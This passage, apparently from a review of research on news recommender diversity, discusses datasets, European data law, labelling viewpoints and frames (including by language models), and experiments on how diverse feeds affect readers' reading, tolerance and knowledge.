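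None of the datasets has labels for the viewpoints in the articles, so researchers would have to extract them from the text, which only EB-NeRD includes. The links in MIND and Adressa had stopped working by May 2025, so other researchers could no longer download the articles as the RADio team did. MIND's categories help little, because a single label for politics does not show whether a reader prefers stories about Democrats or Republicans. Only 30% of MIND's articles are classed as news, and in EB-NeRD only 28,000 of 125,000 are.

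MIND also has no information about who its readers are, which protects their privacy but makes it impossible to check whether a recommender serves some groups worse than others. EB-NeRD gives the gender of only 7% of readers and the age group of only 3%.

These gaps affect Calibration by topic least, since it needs only categories and a reading history. They most affect Representation and Alternative Voices, the measures closest to what people usually mean by diverse news. Benchmarks add to the imbalance because Microsoft and Ekstra Bladet both released their data with competitions that rewarded predicting clicks.

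### European law and public service media

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that one better dataset would not be enough, because parties, minorities and public debates differ between countries and change over time. Commercial publishers have little reason to pay for several datasets. But states have a duty under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights to guarantee diversity in the media, which they have traditionally met through subsidies, limits on ownership and public broadcasters. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek think states should now also support the data that recommender research needs.

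When they wrote in 2025, none of the European Union's new data access laws did this. The Data Governance Act helps people reuse data from public bodies, but it exempts public service broadcasters. The access rights in the Data Act concern connected devices and requests from public authorities. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers data from large online platforms to study the risks those platforms create, but it probably doesn't cover using the data to build an alternative recommender.

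The European Commission has also offered €8 million for a "media data space", where organisations would share content and audience data under common standards. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek expect only limited help from it. Readers click differently on different sites because layouts and algorithms differ, so pooling clicks from ten publishers would obscure the patterns a recommender has to learn. But common standards would make it easier to test a recommender on several datasets, and other organisations could add viewpoint labels.

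Their main proposal is that public service media publish datasets themselves. These broadcasters have varied content, several already run recommenders, and some are legally required to give people diverse information. The European Broadcasting Union, their association, already helps them cooperate on recommendation. The European Union could give only modest support, since individual countries mainly regulate their own public broadcasters.

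The proposal seems sound for data about articles but harder to carry out for data about readers. The ideal dataset that Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek describe would include readers' political leanings and membership of social groups. They accept that privacy can outweigh the benefits, and Vrijenhoek's thesis calls a recommender's processing of such data "undesirable at best and unlawful at worst". A broadcaster could begin with viewpoint labels on articles and anonymous clicks, which would be enough to calculate Representation against the distribution of seats in parliament, but not to find out whether minority readers get worse recommendations.

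### Whether a publisher can pick a flattering measure

A formula that accepts any aspect and any target can also produce almost any result. Vrijenhoek cites Munn's argument that companies interpret the vague principles of "AI ethics" to suit themselves and then carry on as before, and concedes in the thesis that this applies to divergence measures too. The 2024 paper had already warned of "ethics-washing", in which a company keeps a measure only to tick a box.

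In the parliament example, the newspaper with the sorted list could report a score of 0.10, and a critic could calculate 0.73 for the same ten articles. Both would be using the formula correctly, and each could defend their choice of target and their decision about whether order counts.

Vrijenhoek replies that defining a measure forces a company to say exactly what it values. "Our recommendations are diverse" is hard to dispute, but if a company says "Each party's share of mentions is close to its share of seats in parliament, ignoring order", people can ask what readers see first.

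This reply is right about what a published definition makes possible, but a company could still try twenty definitions and publish only the best score. To avoid that suspicion, it could announce its four answers before calculating any scores, and publish the scores for other reasonable settings alongside its own. The American appeals court made a similar point about the Diversity Index when it suggested that public comment might have exposed the index's flaws before the FCC adopted it.

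The names of measures need as much care as the scores, because studies can use the same name for different measures. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) describes a study that used the RADio software without rank weighting, because it concerned an early stage of recommendation in which order doesn't yet matter. The study also redefined Alternative Voices as the difference between the frames in the recommended articles (how they present an issue) and those in the reader's history. In the original measure, the term referred to people from minority groups. A publisher could therefore score well on the new version without quoting anyone from a minority group, and readers of its annual report couldn't tell this from the measure's name alone.

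## Labelling the viewpoints in news articles

To score Representation, the share of each opinion in a list, a publisher has to know which opinion each article expresses. Its database records each article's section, author and date, and an aggregator's also records which newspaper supplied it, but neither has a field for the viewpoint, meaning a position on an issue together with the reasons for it. A person or a program has to infer the viewpoint from the text, and two careful readers may infer different ones.

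Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, give an idea of how much harder it is to label an article's framing than its topic. They tested the same programs on both tasks, using American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The programs had to decide whether an article was mainly about mpox, and which of seven frames it used to present the epidemic, for example as a failure of the public health authorities. The programs were scored with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. A simple program that looks only at which words occur scored 0.90 on topic and 0.28 on frames. Claude Sonnet 4, the language model that did best on frames, scored 0.88 on topic and 0.63 on frames.

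### What the usual stand-ins miss

Most teams use something easier to observe in place of the viewpoint. The debate about Carrow's rent cap shows what each stand-in leaves out.

| Stand-in | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet leaning | Whether the newspaper is left, centre or right | Carrow's daily gets one label, though it prints both the mayor's column and the landlords' reply |
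| Politicians named | Who appears in the article | The mayor counts the same in a friendly interview and in an attack |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative tone | "Families despair as rents soar" is gloomy and favours the cap |
| Stance | For, against or neutral | A landlord who fears bankruptcy and an economist who expects fewer new flats get the same label |
| General frame, such as "economic" | The angle of the article | Both of those opponents, and a shopkeeper who expects tenants to spend more, could be "economic" |

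Labelling articles by their outlet's leaning works best when the outlets are openly partisan. In *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), an expert picked 99 articles from one left-leaning and one right-leaning outlet, and each of three language models agreed with the expert on more than 97% of them.

Names and tone cause more systematic errors in machine labelling. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine labels for bias in headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine. The programs relied on emotional words and on which groups the text named, and they often attributed a quoted speaker's opinion to the author. This matters in news because reporters often quote people they disagree with. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) points to a similar risk with balanced articles whose tone conflicts with their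 position.

### Finding frames in opinion pieces

Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, turned to communication science for something closer to a viewpoint. They worked with Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, and used the American scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition of framing. Entman held that a text frames an issue by making some aspects of it more prominent than others, and that a frame can do four things. Mulder and colleagues illustrate them with the coronavirus:

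- define a problem (a second wave is approaching)
- name a cause (the government's response)
- pass a moral judgement (the response came too late)
- recommend a treatment (measures that take effect once infections reach a set level)

To find out where these appear in a text, the team asked three experts on news framing to mark up an opinion piece about the Dutch farmers' protests and explain their choices. The experts relied mainly on the structure of the article. Opinion writers usually set out the problem in the title and first paragraphs, discuss and judge its causes in the middle, and say what should be done at the end. Interviews do not follow this pattern, so the researchers used only opinion pieces. They collected 214 Dutch-language pieces about Black Lives Matter, the coronavirus, the American elections and the power of large technology companies, each with at least 450 words and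 five paragraphs.

The software then handled each part of the frame separately. For the problem, a topic model trained on 900,000 Dutch articles described the title and opening as a mixture of 1,000 topics, and the software measured the distance between two mixtures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the causes, the team translated the middle paragraphs into English and used an IBM program to assign each paragraph to a category, from broad ("technology and computing") to narrow ("portable computer"). Two articles were close if their categories overlapped. For the moral judgement, the software compared the sentiment of paragraphs in overlapping categories, so two articles that treated the same subject in different tones were far apart. For the treatment, a set of rules picked out sentences containing suggestions from the closing paragraphs, and the IBM program categorised those too.

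The team calculated the distance between two articles as a weighted sum of the four distances. They tried many combinations of weights and kept those that performed best. On all four topics, the causes got a weight of 0.4 and the moral judgement got 0.1, the lowest value allowed.

That is a weak point in the design, because only the moral judgement depends on whether the author approves or disapproves. For example, one column in Carrow's daily might blame landlords for high rents and urge the council to pass the cap, while another blames the council for scaring off landlords and urges it to drop the cap. Both open with rents, discuss landlords and the council, and finish with advice on housing policy. The software would probably place them close together, although a reader would call them opposites.

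### Reordering the list

Mulder and colleagues used the distances to reorder lists of articles on the same topic. Their method, maximal marginal relevance, fills one place at a time with the article that has the highest score:

score(i) = λ × Rel(i) − (1 − λ) × max [1 − Div(i, j)]

Rel(i) is the relevance of article i, based on the words it shares with a search query. Div(i, j) is the distance between articles i and j, and the maximum picks out the most similar article already in the list. λ sets the balance, from diversity alone at 0 to relevance alone at 1.

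Suppose column A, which supports the rent cap, ranks first. Column B has a relevance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.1 from A, and column C has a relevance of 0.5 and a distance of 0.8 from A. With λ at 0.5, B scores 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 and C scores 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so C takes second place. With λ at 1, B would take second place.

Averaged over the four topics, the diversity of three-article lists rose from 0.55 at λ = 1 to 0.79 at λ = 0, while relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27. The diversity score came from an earlier study and is a form of intra-list distance. Half of it depends on which of 20 broad subjects each article belongs to, and the other half on the articles' mixtures in the topic model. The published gain in "viewpoint diversity" is therefore strictly a gain in the variety of subjects within a topic. The method also used the same topic model to choose the articles, which gave it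 an advantage on this score. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may explain why the earlier study, which kept the topic model out of its method, reported only 0.41. The choice of score may also explain the low weight for moral judgement, since tone has no direct effect on the score.

The more weight the reordering gave to diversity, the fewer publishers appeared in the lists. The most frequent articles appeared two to four times as often at λ = 0 as at λ = 1. An article unlike all the others is a good choice for almost every list, and Mulder and colleagues warn that such articles may also be more extreme.

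### What Blendle's readers did

The team then tested the method on 2,076 Blendle users who had each clicked at least four recommendations in the previous two weeks. One random group saw lists chosen only for relevance, and the other saw lists chosen only for diversity. Three recommendations appeared beneath each of two articles a day, six days a week, for two weeks. The news was mostly about the pandemic by then, so 18 of the 24 articles were about the coronavirus and none were about Black Lives Matter.

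| Measure | Relevance | Diversity | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per set of three, per reader who finished the original article | 0.31 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clicks per recommended article | 0.11 | 0.087 | No |
| Share of opened articles read to the end | not given | not given | No |
| Share of finished articles marked as a favourite | not given | not given | No |

Mulder and colleagues describe the two groups' behaviour as largely comparable. That is fair for readers who had opened an article, but the fall from 0.31 to 0.25 is a loss of about a fifth of the clicks, which a commercial publisher would notice. The test compared the two extremes of λ, so a milder setting might lose fewer clicks. Presentation also mattered in the diversity group, where readers opened articles with a thumbnail image more often and articles with more favourites got more clicks (a correlation of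 0.57).

The experiment shows that regular users will read lists chosen in this way, but it can't show that they saw more viewpoints, because nobody asked them or had people check the articles.

### Labels richer than "for" and "against"

In *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions* (Draws, Inel and colleagues, 2022), people labelled each text in two ways. They rated its stance from −3 (strongly opposing) to 3 (strongly supporting), and they chose one or more of seven "logics of evaluation", the general kinds of reason behind the stance. Supporters of the rent cap might argue that tenants deserve a secure home (moral), that most residents want it (popular) or that it worked elsewhere (functional). Opponents might say that it breaks the law (civic) or stops builders from building (economic). The other two logics appeal to what is sustainable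 or natural (ecological) and to truth, faith or beauty (inspired). Because the list is the same for every issue, a publisher wouldn't need a new scheme for each debate.

The team tried the labels on 169 tweets about atheism, Donald Trump and the feminist movement. Sixty-six crowd workers supplied about seven sets of labels per tweet. Two researchers also labelled 34 of the tweets separately, then resolved their disagreements in discussion with a third. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

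| Comparison | Stance | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with one another | 0.69 | 0.23 or lower |
| Two researchers, before discussion | 0.84 | 1.0 for ecological, 0.58 for moral, below 0.07 for the other five |
| Combined crowd label with the researchers' agreed label | 0.84 | 1.0 for ecological, 0.58 for moral, 0.36 for popular, low for the rest |

The crowd labelled stance well. Its combined label fell on the same side as the researchers' for 97% of the tweets and on exactly the same point of the seven-point scale for 53%. Its labels for the logics were less dependable. Draws and colleagues call them acceptably reliable, partly because workers filled in each other's gaps, but even the people who designed the scheme barely agreed on most of the logics until they discussed them. Workers who labelled the same tweet twice chose exactly the same logics only 38% of the time.

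It is also unclear how much readers notice the extra detail. Draws and colleagues showed each of 90 people two sets of six tweets about feminism, one chosen with the new labels and one with three tweets for and three against. The first set seemed more diverse to 56% of them, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The researchers then recruited another 110 people and excluded one pair of sets, in which four of the six tweets were extreme. Among the remaining 159 people, 61% found the first set more diverse (p = 0.007), but with that pair included, the result for all 200 was not significant. They had registered the first test in advance and present the second as exploratory, so the second result is tentative.

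A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), a dialogue system chose opposing views to show 63 people on one contested issue. When it used a separate stance on each concept within the issue, people saw a wider range of views, but they did not justify their own opinions in more depth or reconstruct the opposing views more accurately overall.

Crowd labels are expensive as well. At 50 cents per set of labels, each tweet cost about $3.50 to label. At that rate, a publisher with 200 items a day, like the BBC, would pay around $700 a day. Articles would probably cost more, because they take much longer to read than tweets.

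### Fifteen frames in Brazilian and Danish news

Dattawad and colleagues used software to label every article and built the labels into the recommender. They took 15 general frames from the Media Frames Corpus, a hand-labelled collection of American news on three policy issues. The frames include Economic, Morality, Crime and Punishment, and Fairness and Equality. A language model trained on that corpus predicted the single most prominent frame in each article. The model was right for 67% of the articles in the corpus's test set, but only 53% of 300 Portuguese news articles.

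The recommender scores an article by its similarity to the reader's past reading plus λ times its similarity in frame. A negative λ favours frames the reader has seen less of, so λ works differently here than in the Blendle study. The team tested seven values of λ on a Brazilian dataset from the publisher Globo and on the Ekstra Bladet data. They also adapted RADio's divergence scores to frames. Calibration compares the recommended frames with the reader's history, and Representation compares them with the whole dataset. All figures are multiplied by 100.

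| λ | Brazil: AUC | Brazil: Calibration | Brazil: Representation | Denmark: AUC | Denmark: Calibration | Denmark: Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66.8 | 78.5 | 49.8 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| −0.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| 0 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 43.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 73.7 |

In Brazil the setting worked as the team intended. As λ fell, the recommended frames moved further from the reader's habits. At the extreme, accuracy was 11 points lower and readers saw an average of 1.8 frames that were new to them. The Danish results are much less clear. Representation was highest at λ = 1, where the recommender favoured familiar frames, and readers saw an average of only 0.2 new frames at λ = −1. Ekstra Bladet's readers had already seen 11.8 of the 15 frames, compared with 3.8 in Brazil, so there were few new frames left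 to show them.

Dattawad and colleagues take a higher Representation score to mean more diverse frames, but grant that other goals could call for a low score. Because the score is a divergence, it measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so a list made up entirely of one rare frame would also score high.

The labels themselves are a bigger worry. The model was weakest on Morality, Fairness and Equality, and Quality of Life, and it assigned these three labels to 40% of the Brazilian articles and 53% of the Danish ones. It labelled a third of Ekstra Bladet's articles Morality and only 0.3% Political, although the newspaper files a fifth of them under news. Ekstra Bladet is a tabloid and may moralise that much, but it seems at least as likely that a model trained on American policy debates mislabels Danish celebrity stories.

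The frames also overlap with simpler features. They explained 38% of the variation in sentiment in the Brazilian articles and 20% in the Danish ones. They were also moderately associated with newspaper section in the Danish articles (Cramér's V of 0.33), so a recommender that varies frames also varies subjects. Dattawad and colleagues point out that a reader who wants several perspectives on one subject may get other subjects instead.

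### How well language models agree with people

A general-purpose language model can label articles from a written description of the labels, without training on labelled articles. Kunjar and colleagues tested this on 100 of their mpox articles. Two researchers who had written the definitions of the seven frames first labelled the articles independently and reached a kappa of 0.57. After discussing their differences, they labelled the articles again and reached 0.84. Claude scored 0.63 against one researcher's final labels, and the open models scored between 0.46 and 0.52.

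The averages don't show how widely scores varied between frames. Claude reached 0.95 on a frame about racial disparities and the name "monkeypox", which has obvious keywords, but only 0.42 on one about how strongly the authorities should respond. The two researchers had started at 0.48 on that second frame and reached 0.74 by discussing it. Giving an open model human feedback did not produce the same improvement. This evidence suggests that a good language model is about as reliable as a careful person on a first reading, and that the frames it labels poorly are often ones whose meaning people have not yet agreed on.

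Other recent tests vary widely.

| Study | Material | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) | Stance of sentences in news on the Russo-Ukrainian war | kappa 0.77 | kappa 0.58 and 0.62 |
| Banik and colleagues | Bias in posts on Israel and Palestine | kappa 0.65–0.68 | kappa 0.34 for GPT-5 without definitions |
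| *Framing the Narrative* (2026) | Stance of 200 texts | correlation 0.77 | correlation 0.85 for three models combined |

The weakest results come from *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 12,000 news articles, split equally between left, centre and right by existing labels. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, and had a kappa of 0.22. The labels are coarse, and the models may not have had the same instructions as the people who made them, so not all of the disagreement is model error. Stronger models have come out since, but the contrast with the 97% on openly partisan outlets suggests that results from easy material won't carry over to an ordinary front page. Many tests also use tweets or headlines, and *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*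 (2025) notes that the stance of whole articles remains relatively understudied.

### Errors that favour one side

Random labelling mistakes make a diversity score less precise, but mistakes that fall more heavily on one side push it in a particular direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it. One model labelled only 27.9% as opposed and the other two 43.9%, mostly because they labelled strong positions as neutral. None of four ways of wording the instructions fixed this. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models. Most overused the label "center", while one open model, Llama 3.1, leaned to one side.

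Some labelling errors depend on the party. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four sets of model labels for comments on German parties' TikTok videos all put the highest rate of anti-immigrant comments under videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU, ahead of the far-right AfD. Crowd workers' labels showed roughly equal rates and did not put the CDU/CSU ahead. Names can also affect a model's output. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a party cue changes the sentiment label models give to the same statement, and *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites another finding that most models rated left-leaning sources in Bangladesh as more credible. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models relabelled Russian economic news for a study of whom state media credit and blame, and their labels led to opposing conclusions.

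Suppose Carrow's daily newspaper wants to give equal room to both sides of the rent cap debate. Its model correctly labels 90% of the articles in favour but only 60% of those against, and labels the rest neutral. If the newspaper adjusts its recommender until the labels balance, a list of 50 articles could contain 20 for the cap and 30 against. The model would label 18 articles as for and 18 as against, and the publisher would report a perfect balance.

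The effect of labelling errors on a diversity score depends on the target used for comparison. If a newspaper compares its recommendation list with its own candidate pool and the same model labels both, the errors affect both in the same way and largely cancel out. They don't cancel if the target is an equal share for each viewpoint or comes from an election result. Even with the pool as the target, a model that labels nearly every article neutral would make every list look like a good match.

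Neither an overall accuracy figure nor a correct total would reveal the problem. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, which was exactly the true share, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. Carrow's daily would need the error rate for each side separately, from a sample that people have labelled. It could then divide 18 by 0.9 and 18 by 0.6 to recover the true 20 and 30. The Australian regulator could apply the same kind of correction to a classifier for local news. The daily's error rates hold only for that model and that debate, so it would have to measure them again when either one changed.

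## Experiments on whether measured diversity affects readers

With corrected labels, Carrow's daily newspaper could calculate what share of a list opposes the rent cap, but it still wouldn't know whether the list benefits its readers. The measures based on theories of democracy imply that a list that scores well should. If equal Representation serves deliberation, for example, readers of such lists should become more willing to listen to the other side, or at least know more about it.

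Measured diversity can affect readers only if they read some of the articles that raise the diversity score, and those articles change what they know or think. Researchers often also ask whether readers notice that their news is more diverse, but readers may not need to notice. For example, a tenant can learn the landlords' argument from an article without realising that software recommended the article for balance.

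### How three experiments built their feeds

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) built a news app that collected articles from six German-language Swiss outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet each one came from. Participants used it for five weeks. The final sample had 151 people, of whom 88 saw the newest articles first (the chronological group), 35 saw articles that matched their politics (the narrow group) and 28 saw a politically mixed selection (the diverse group).

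The team used more than 20 policy questions to give each participant two scores between −1 and 1, one for left or right and one for conservative or liberal. Each article then got the weighted average scores of the people who had read it for more than ten seconds. A like tripled a reader's weight, saving the article doubled it, and a dislike on political grounds reduced it to zero. If a reader at −0.6 likes an article and another at 0.2 only reads it, the article's score is (3 × −0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = −0.4. At least five people in the chronological group had to read an article before the software could recommend it to the other groups, which is partly why the chronological group was so large.

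This method needs no viewpoint labels, but Heitz and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may reflect who reads an article more than what the article argues. When they checked 100 articles by hand, the topics and positions mostly matched the scores.

On each political dimension, the target for the narrow feed was four articles from the reader's own position and one from each neighbouring position. The diverse feed followed Helberger's account of a participatory recommender, and its target covered all nine positions, with more articles near the centre. But this target favoured the reader's own side. For a reader at the far left, it contained 13 articles from the left, four from the centre and five from the right. The printed procedure stops when no position has more than one article left to place, so positions with a target of one would never appear. This may be a slip, because according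 to the text every political orientation gets at least one article. Anyone repeating the study would have to ask which version the app used.

Several of the same researchers then varied the visibility of political parties in *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023). For four weeks before the state election in Lower Saxony, Germany, on 9 October 2022, participants used an app with articles from four regional and two national newspapers. One group of 65 people saw the news as published, and 78 people saw a feed that gave priority to small parties. Informfully's *Deliberative Diversity*, the documentation for a reusable version of the software, describes how it sorts articles. Articles that mention at least one minority or opposition party count as small-party news, and those that mention only majority or governing parties count as large-party news. The software then alternates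 between political and other articles, so a reader in the small-party condition might get two small-party articles, then two non-political ones, then two more small-party articles.

The team calls its feed deliberative, but in the scheme of Vrijenhoek and colleagues, deliberation requires equal room for every position, and favouring small parties is closer to the inverse target of the critical theory. The original plan would have allowed a clearer test. The project's web page, Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News*, describes one group that would see parties in proportion to the polls, another that would see every party equally often, and a third that would see the three largest disproportionately often. The team's poster, *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (2023), compares only the two groups above.

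Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *It ain't easy*, came closest to testing the five measures themselves. They varied two of them, Activation (how emotional the articles are) and Alternative Voices (how much minority groups appear). Activating language was low or high, and alternative voices were low, medium or high. The 715 participants each took part once, so the experiment tested only a single exposure to diverse news. According to snurb.info's *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification* (2024), a blog report on a conference talk about the study, the articles concerned a proposed Dutch transgender law, and participants voted on it after browsing.

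### Whether readers notice

At the end of the Swiss study, participants rated whether the app had covered a broad range of news, treated political opinions impartially, included several opinions and fitted their own views. The three groups' answers did not differ significantly, even after the team accounted for how much people had read. Participants gave the app an average of 3.80 out of 5 for including several opinions.

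One likely reason is that every group got news from the same six outlets without seeing the outlets' names. In the film and recipe experiments by Jesse and colleagues, people could similarly pick out only the most repetitive list, if any. Reader surveys are therefore a poor way to check a diversity score unless the lists differ a great deal.

Heitz and colleagues suggest that not noticing may even have helped. Earlier research found that people sometimes harden their views when they meet opposing ones, and participants who don't know that an algorithm is selecting their news have less to react against. This is a guess, because no group in the study was told about the algorithm. If it is right, publishers would have to weigh this benefit against the case for being open about how they select news.

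Publishers can also label articles to draw readers' attention to them. Mattis, Groot Kormelink and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging News Readers*, asked 580 Dutch speakers to pick one of four articles in each of four rounds. The choices were always current affairs, sport, finance and entertainment. In three of the rounds, the current affairs article had a red label. One label read "most read", another stated that 85% of readers found the article important to know about, and the third stated that reading it would make the reader a better-informed citizen. Such labels are nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any.

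None of the labels had a significant effect. The odds of choosing the current affairs article were 1.21 to 1.27 times as high with a label as without one, a difference that could be chance. Only 13% of participants could later pick out the wording of all three labels. Among the 326 who remembered the labels reasonably well, the odds were 1.47 times as high with the 85% label, a significant difference. But people who remember a label may be more attentive, or may remember it because they chose that article, so random assignment no longer rules out these other explanations. In follow-up interviews with 13 other people, one compared the labels to advertisements and immediately distrusted them.

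The order of the articles had a much stronger effect, although nothing on the page drew attention to it. Readers were almost twice as likely to choose the top article as one lower down, so a recommender's choices can evidently influence readers who don't notice them.

### Whether readers read what is offered

Heitz and colleagues measured the distance between each participant's political score and the scores of the articles they read. It averaged 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the chronological group and 0.43 in the diverse group. All three differences were significant, so the feed did change what people read. Participants spent an average of 6.7 hours in the app over the five weeks, with no significant difference between the groups.

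However, the diverse group read articles only 0.08 further from their own politics than the chronological group did, while the narrow group read articles 0.14 closer. The diverse feed was a milder treatment than the narrow one because the newest articles from six outlets are already quite mixed. The distances also rely on the same readership-based scores that the software used to build the feeds, so they are good evidence that people read what the software offered but weaker evidence that people encountered unfamiliar arguments.

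In Lower Saxony, the small-party feed led people to read more about the Greens, the Liberals and the parties grouped as "others". The poster lists no significant rise for the far right.

Newspapers' own tests show that changing recommendations often affects what people read less than what they are shown. At Aftenposten, personalisation spread the articles it showed more evenly across sections, but less than a third of that change carried over to clicks. In Mulder and colleagues' test at Blendle, diverse lists drew fewer clicks per set than relevance-only lists.

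*Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026) compared three ways of diversifying recommendations over two weeks on a large news platform. Two of them aimed to make the articles in a list less similar, one measuring similarity by shared words and the other by embeddings from the language model BERT. The version with embeddings made lists more varied and raised the share of recommendations that people clicked. In a follow-up study, users also found its recommendations more relevant. The result may differ from Blendle's because the tests used different kinds of diversity. Avoiding near-duplicates removes articles that few people want to read twice, while Blendle's test replaced relevant articles with less relevant ones. More clicks help a publisher's budget, but they don't show that readers saw more viewpoints.

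Placement can also direct readers to a particular subject. In a one-week experiment with a British news app, *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) found that placing environmental articles prominently and highlighting them led people to choose them more often, read them for longer and remember more. Rewriting the articles in simpler language had no significant effect. Neither change made people less satisfied. *Nudging News Engagement*, Mattis's 2025 doctoral thesis, includes this experiment and describes the effects of nudging as relatively small, with people about 1.5 times as likely to click on a promoted article. Mattis calls these effects "by no means a silver bullet" but adds that small effects may build up over time.

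In the largest recent experiment, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) randomly divided 37,561 readers of The Washington Post into two groups that searched the same archive. One group also got AI-written answers, with links to articles, above the ordinary results. That group's reading shifted towards less popular topics, but its readers also had more topics in common. Both can happen because readers who cover more topics have more chances to overlap with each other. This matters for measures such as Fragmentation, because wider individual reading doesn't have to reduce the shared public agenda. But the study counted AI answers shown on the screen as consumption, along with the articles people opened, and people may glance at an answer without reading it.

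*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news platform, warns that a platform's exposure logs do not capture everything its users see, and that clicks are an incomplete sign of attention. For example, a reader who scrolls past the headline "Landlords attack rent cap" without clicking may still learn that landlords object.

### Whether attitudes or knowledge change

After five weeks, the Swiss participants answered questions about seven outcomes. The table compares the diverse group with the chronological group. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors in the model.

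| Outcome | Partial eta squared | p |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of opposing views | 0.097 | < 0.001 |
| Belief that journalism helps solve society's problems | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Preference for news with opposing views | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Preference for news with majority views | 0.014 | 0.159 |
| Political knowledge, interest and confidence | 0.008 | 0.279 |
| Usefulness of the news | 0.003 | 0.495 |
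| Political participation | 0.001 | 0.754 |

Only the result for tolerance remains significant after correcting for testing seven outcomes. It is based on one question about how far people agreed that they could relate to opinions different from their own. Heitz and colleagues conclude that diverse recommendations may have a depolarising effect, especially on conservatives.

With the published coefficients, the estimated effect of the diverse feed is 1.443 − 2.567 × position, where position runs from 0 for the most conservative reader to 1 for the most liberal. On the five-point scale, that is a gain of 1.4 points at the conservative end, a gain of 0.2 in the middle and a loss of 1.1 at the liberal end. Heitz and colleagues describe this as a smaller increase among liberals, but by this formula the effect turns negative at a position of about 0.56. The estimates at the extremes are the least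 certain, since 28 people can't have included many strong conservatives and strong liberals. Still, the table's figures for the diverse feed describe the conservative end of the scale, not the average reader.

Another weakness of the sample is that Heitz and colleagues invited only the more active of their 265 recruits to the final survey. If they assigned exactly a fifth of the recruits to each of the two smaller groups, 66% of the narrow group reached the final sample but only 53% of the diverse group did. People who disliked the diverse feed may have dropped out, leaving a more tolerant group. Asking participants about their tolerance before the study began would have helped rule this out.

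In Lower Saxony, the feed affected knowledge more clearly than opinions. *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* reports that people who saw more about small parties, which the poster specifies as the Liberals and the far right, knew more about those parties' candidates. This is a modest form of learning, since reading more articles that name a candidate makes people more likely to recognise the name. Party preferences didn't differ between the groups. More people in one group voted for the Social Democrats, but in an analysis of 143 participants, only their preferences for that party before and after the study predicted the vote. The 2023 paper also found that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes to its issues. But people choose how much to read, so this could reflect an interest they already had.

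The Dutch experiment found even less of an effect. It measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of the group concerned and political participation. *It ain't easy* reports that diversity had at best very small effects on these once the analysis controlled for people's characteristics and existing attitudes. Extreme diversification may also have made people less satisfied.

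Diverse news may also help one democratic goal while hurting another. *Media Diversity Policies for the Public* followed Americans through five rounds of surveys during the 2008 presidential campaign. People who consumed a lot of both liberal and conservative views knew more about politics but took part in it less. The study didn't assign anyone's news, so people who like to weigh both sides may be less inclined to campaign. If the exposure itself reduces participation, a feed that meets the deliberative standard could fail the participatory one.

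### What people read elsewhere

Some critics doubt the whole approach of "diversity by design", which means building diversity into the recommender. In *Diversifying for Democracy*, Møller Hartley and Petrucci analysed how news recommender researchers describe diversity. snurb.info's *The Assumptions Built into (Research on) News Recommender Systems* (2023) reports their presentation of the findings, which covered 32 articles. They found that researchers commonly assume people will consume diverse news if a recommender shows it to them. They also objected that data from one site don't show what news a person gets elsewhere, that journalism does more than cover politics, and that researchers take the need for recommenders for granted.

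The first objection is partly right. In the experiments above, people read more of something when their feed offered more of it, but their reading changed less than the feed did. *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences*, a study of Flemish readers, notes that scholars no longer assume that a diverse offer leads to varied reading. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020), a joint manifesto, also held that formalising diversity is not enough, and called for researchers, regulators and industry to test the long-term effects of diverse recommendations. A publisher that reports only what it displayed is still open to the objection, and can answer it by separately reporting what people read.

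The point about other sources is harder to answer. Jonas may read only football in his newspaper's app but hear about the city budget on the radio. In the Swiss study, people who used more news outside the app scored higher on political knowledge, participation and tolerance, while the feed significantly affected only tolerance. Other news sources may matter more for knowledge than the app did, although part of the association could arise because interested people seek out more news.

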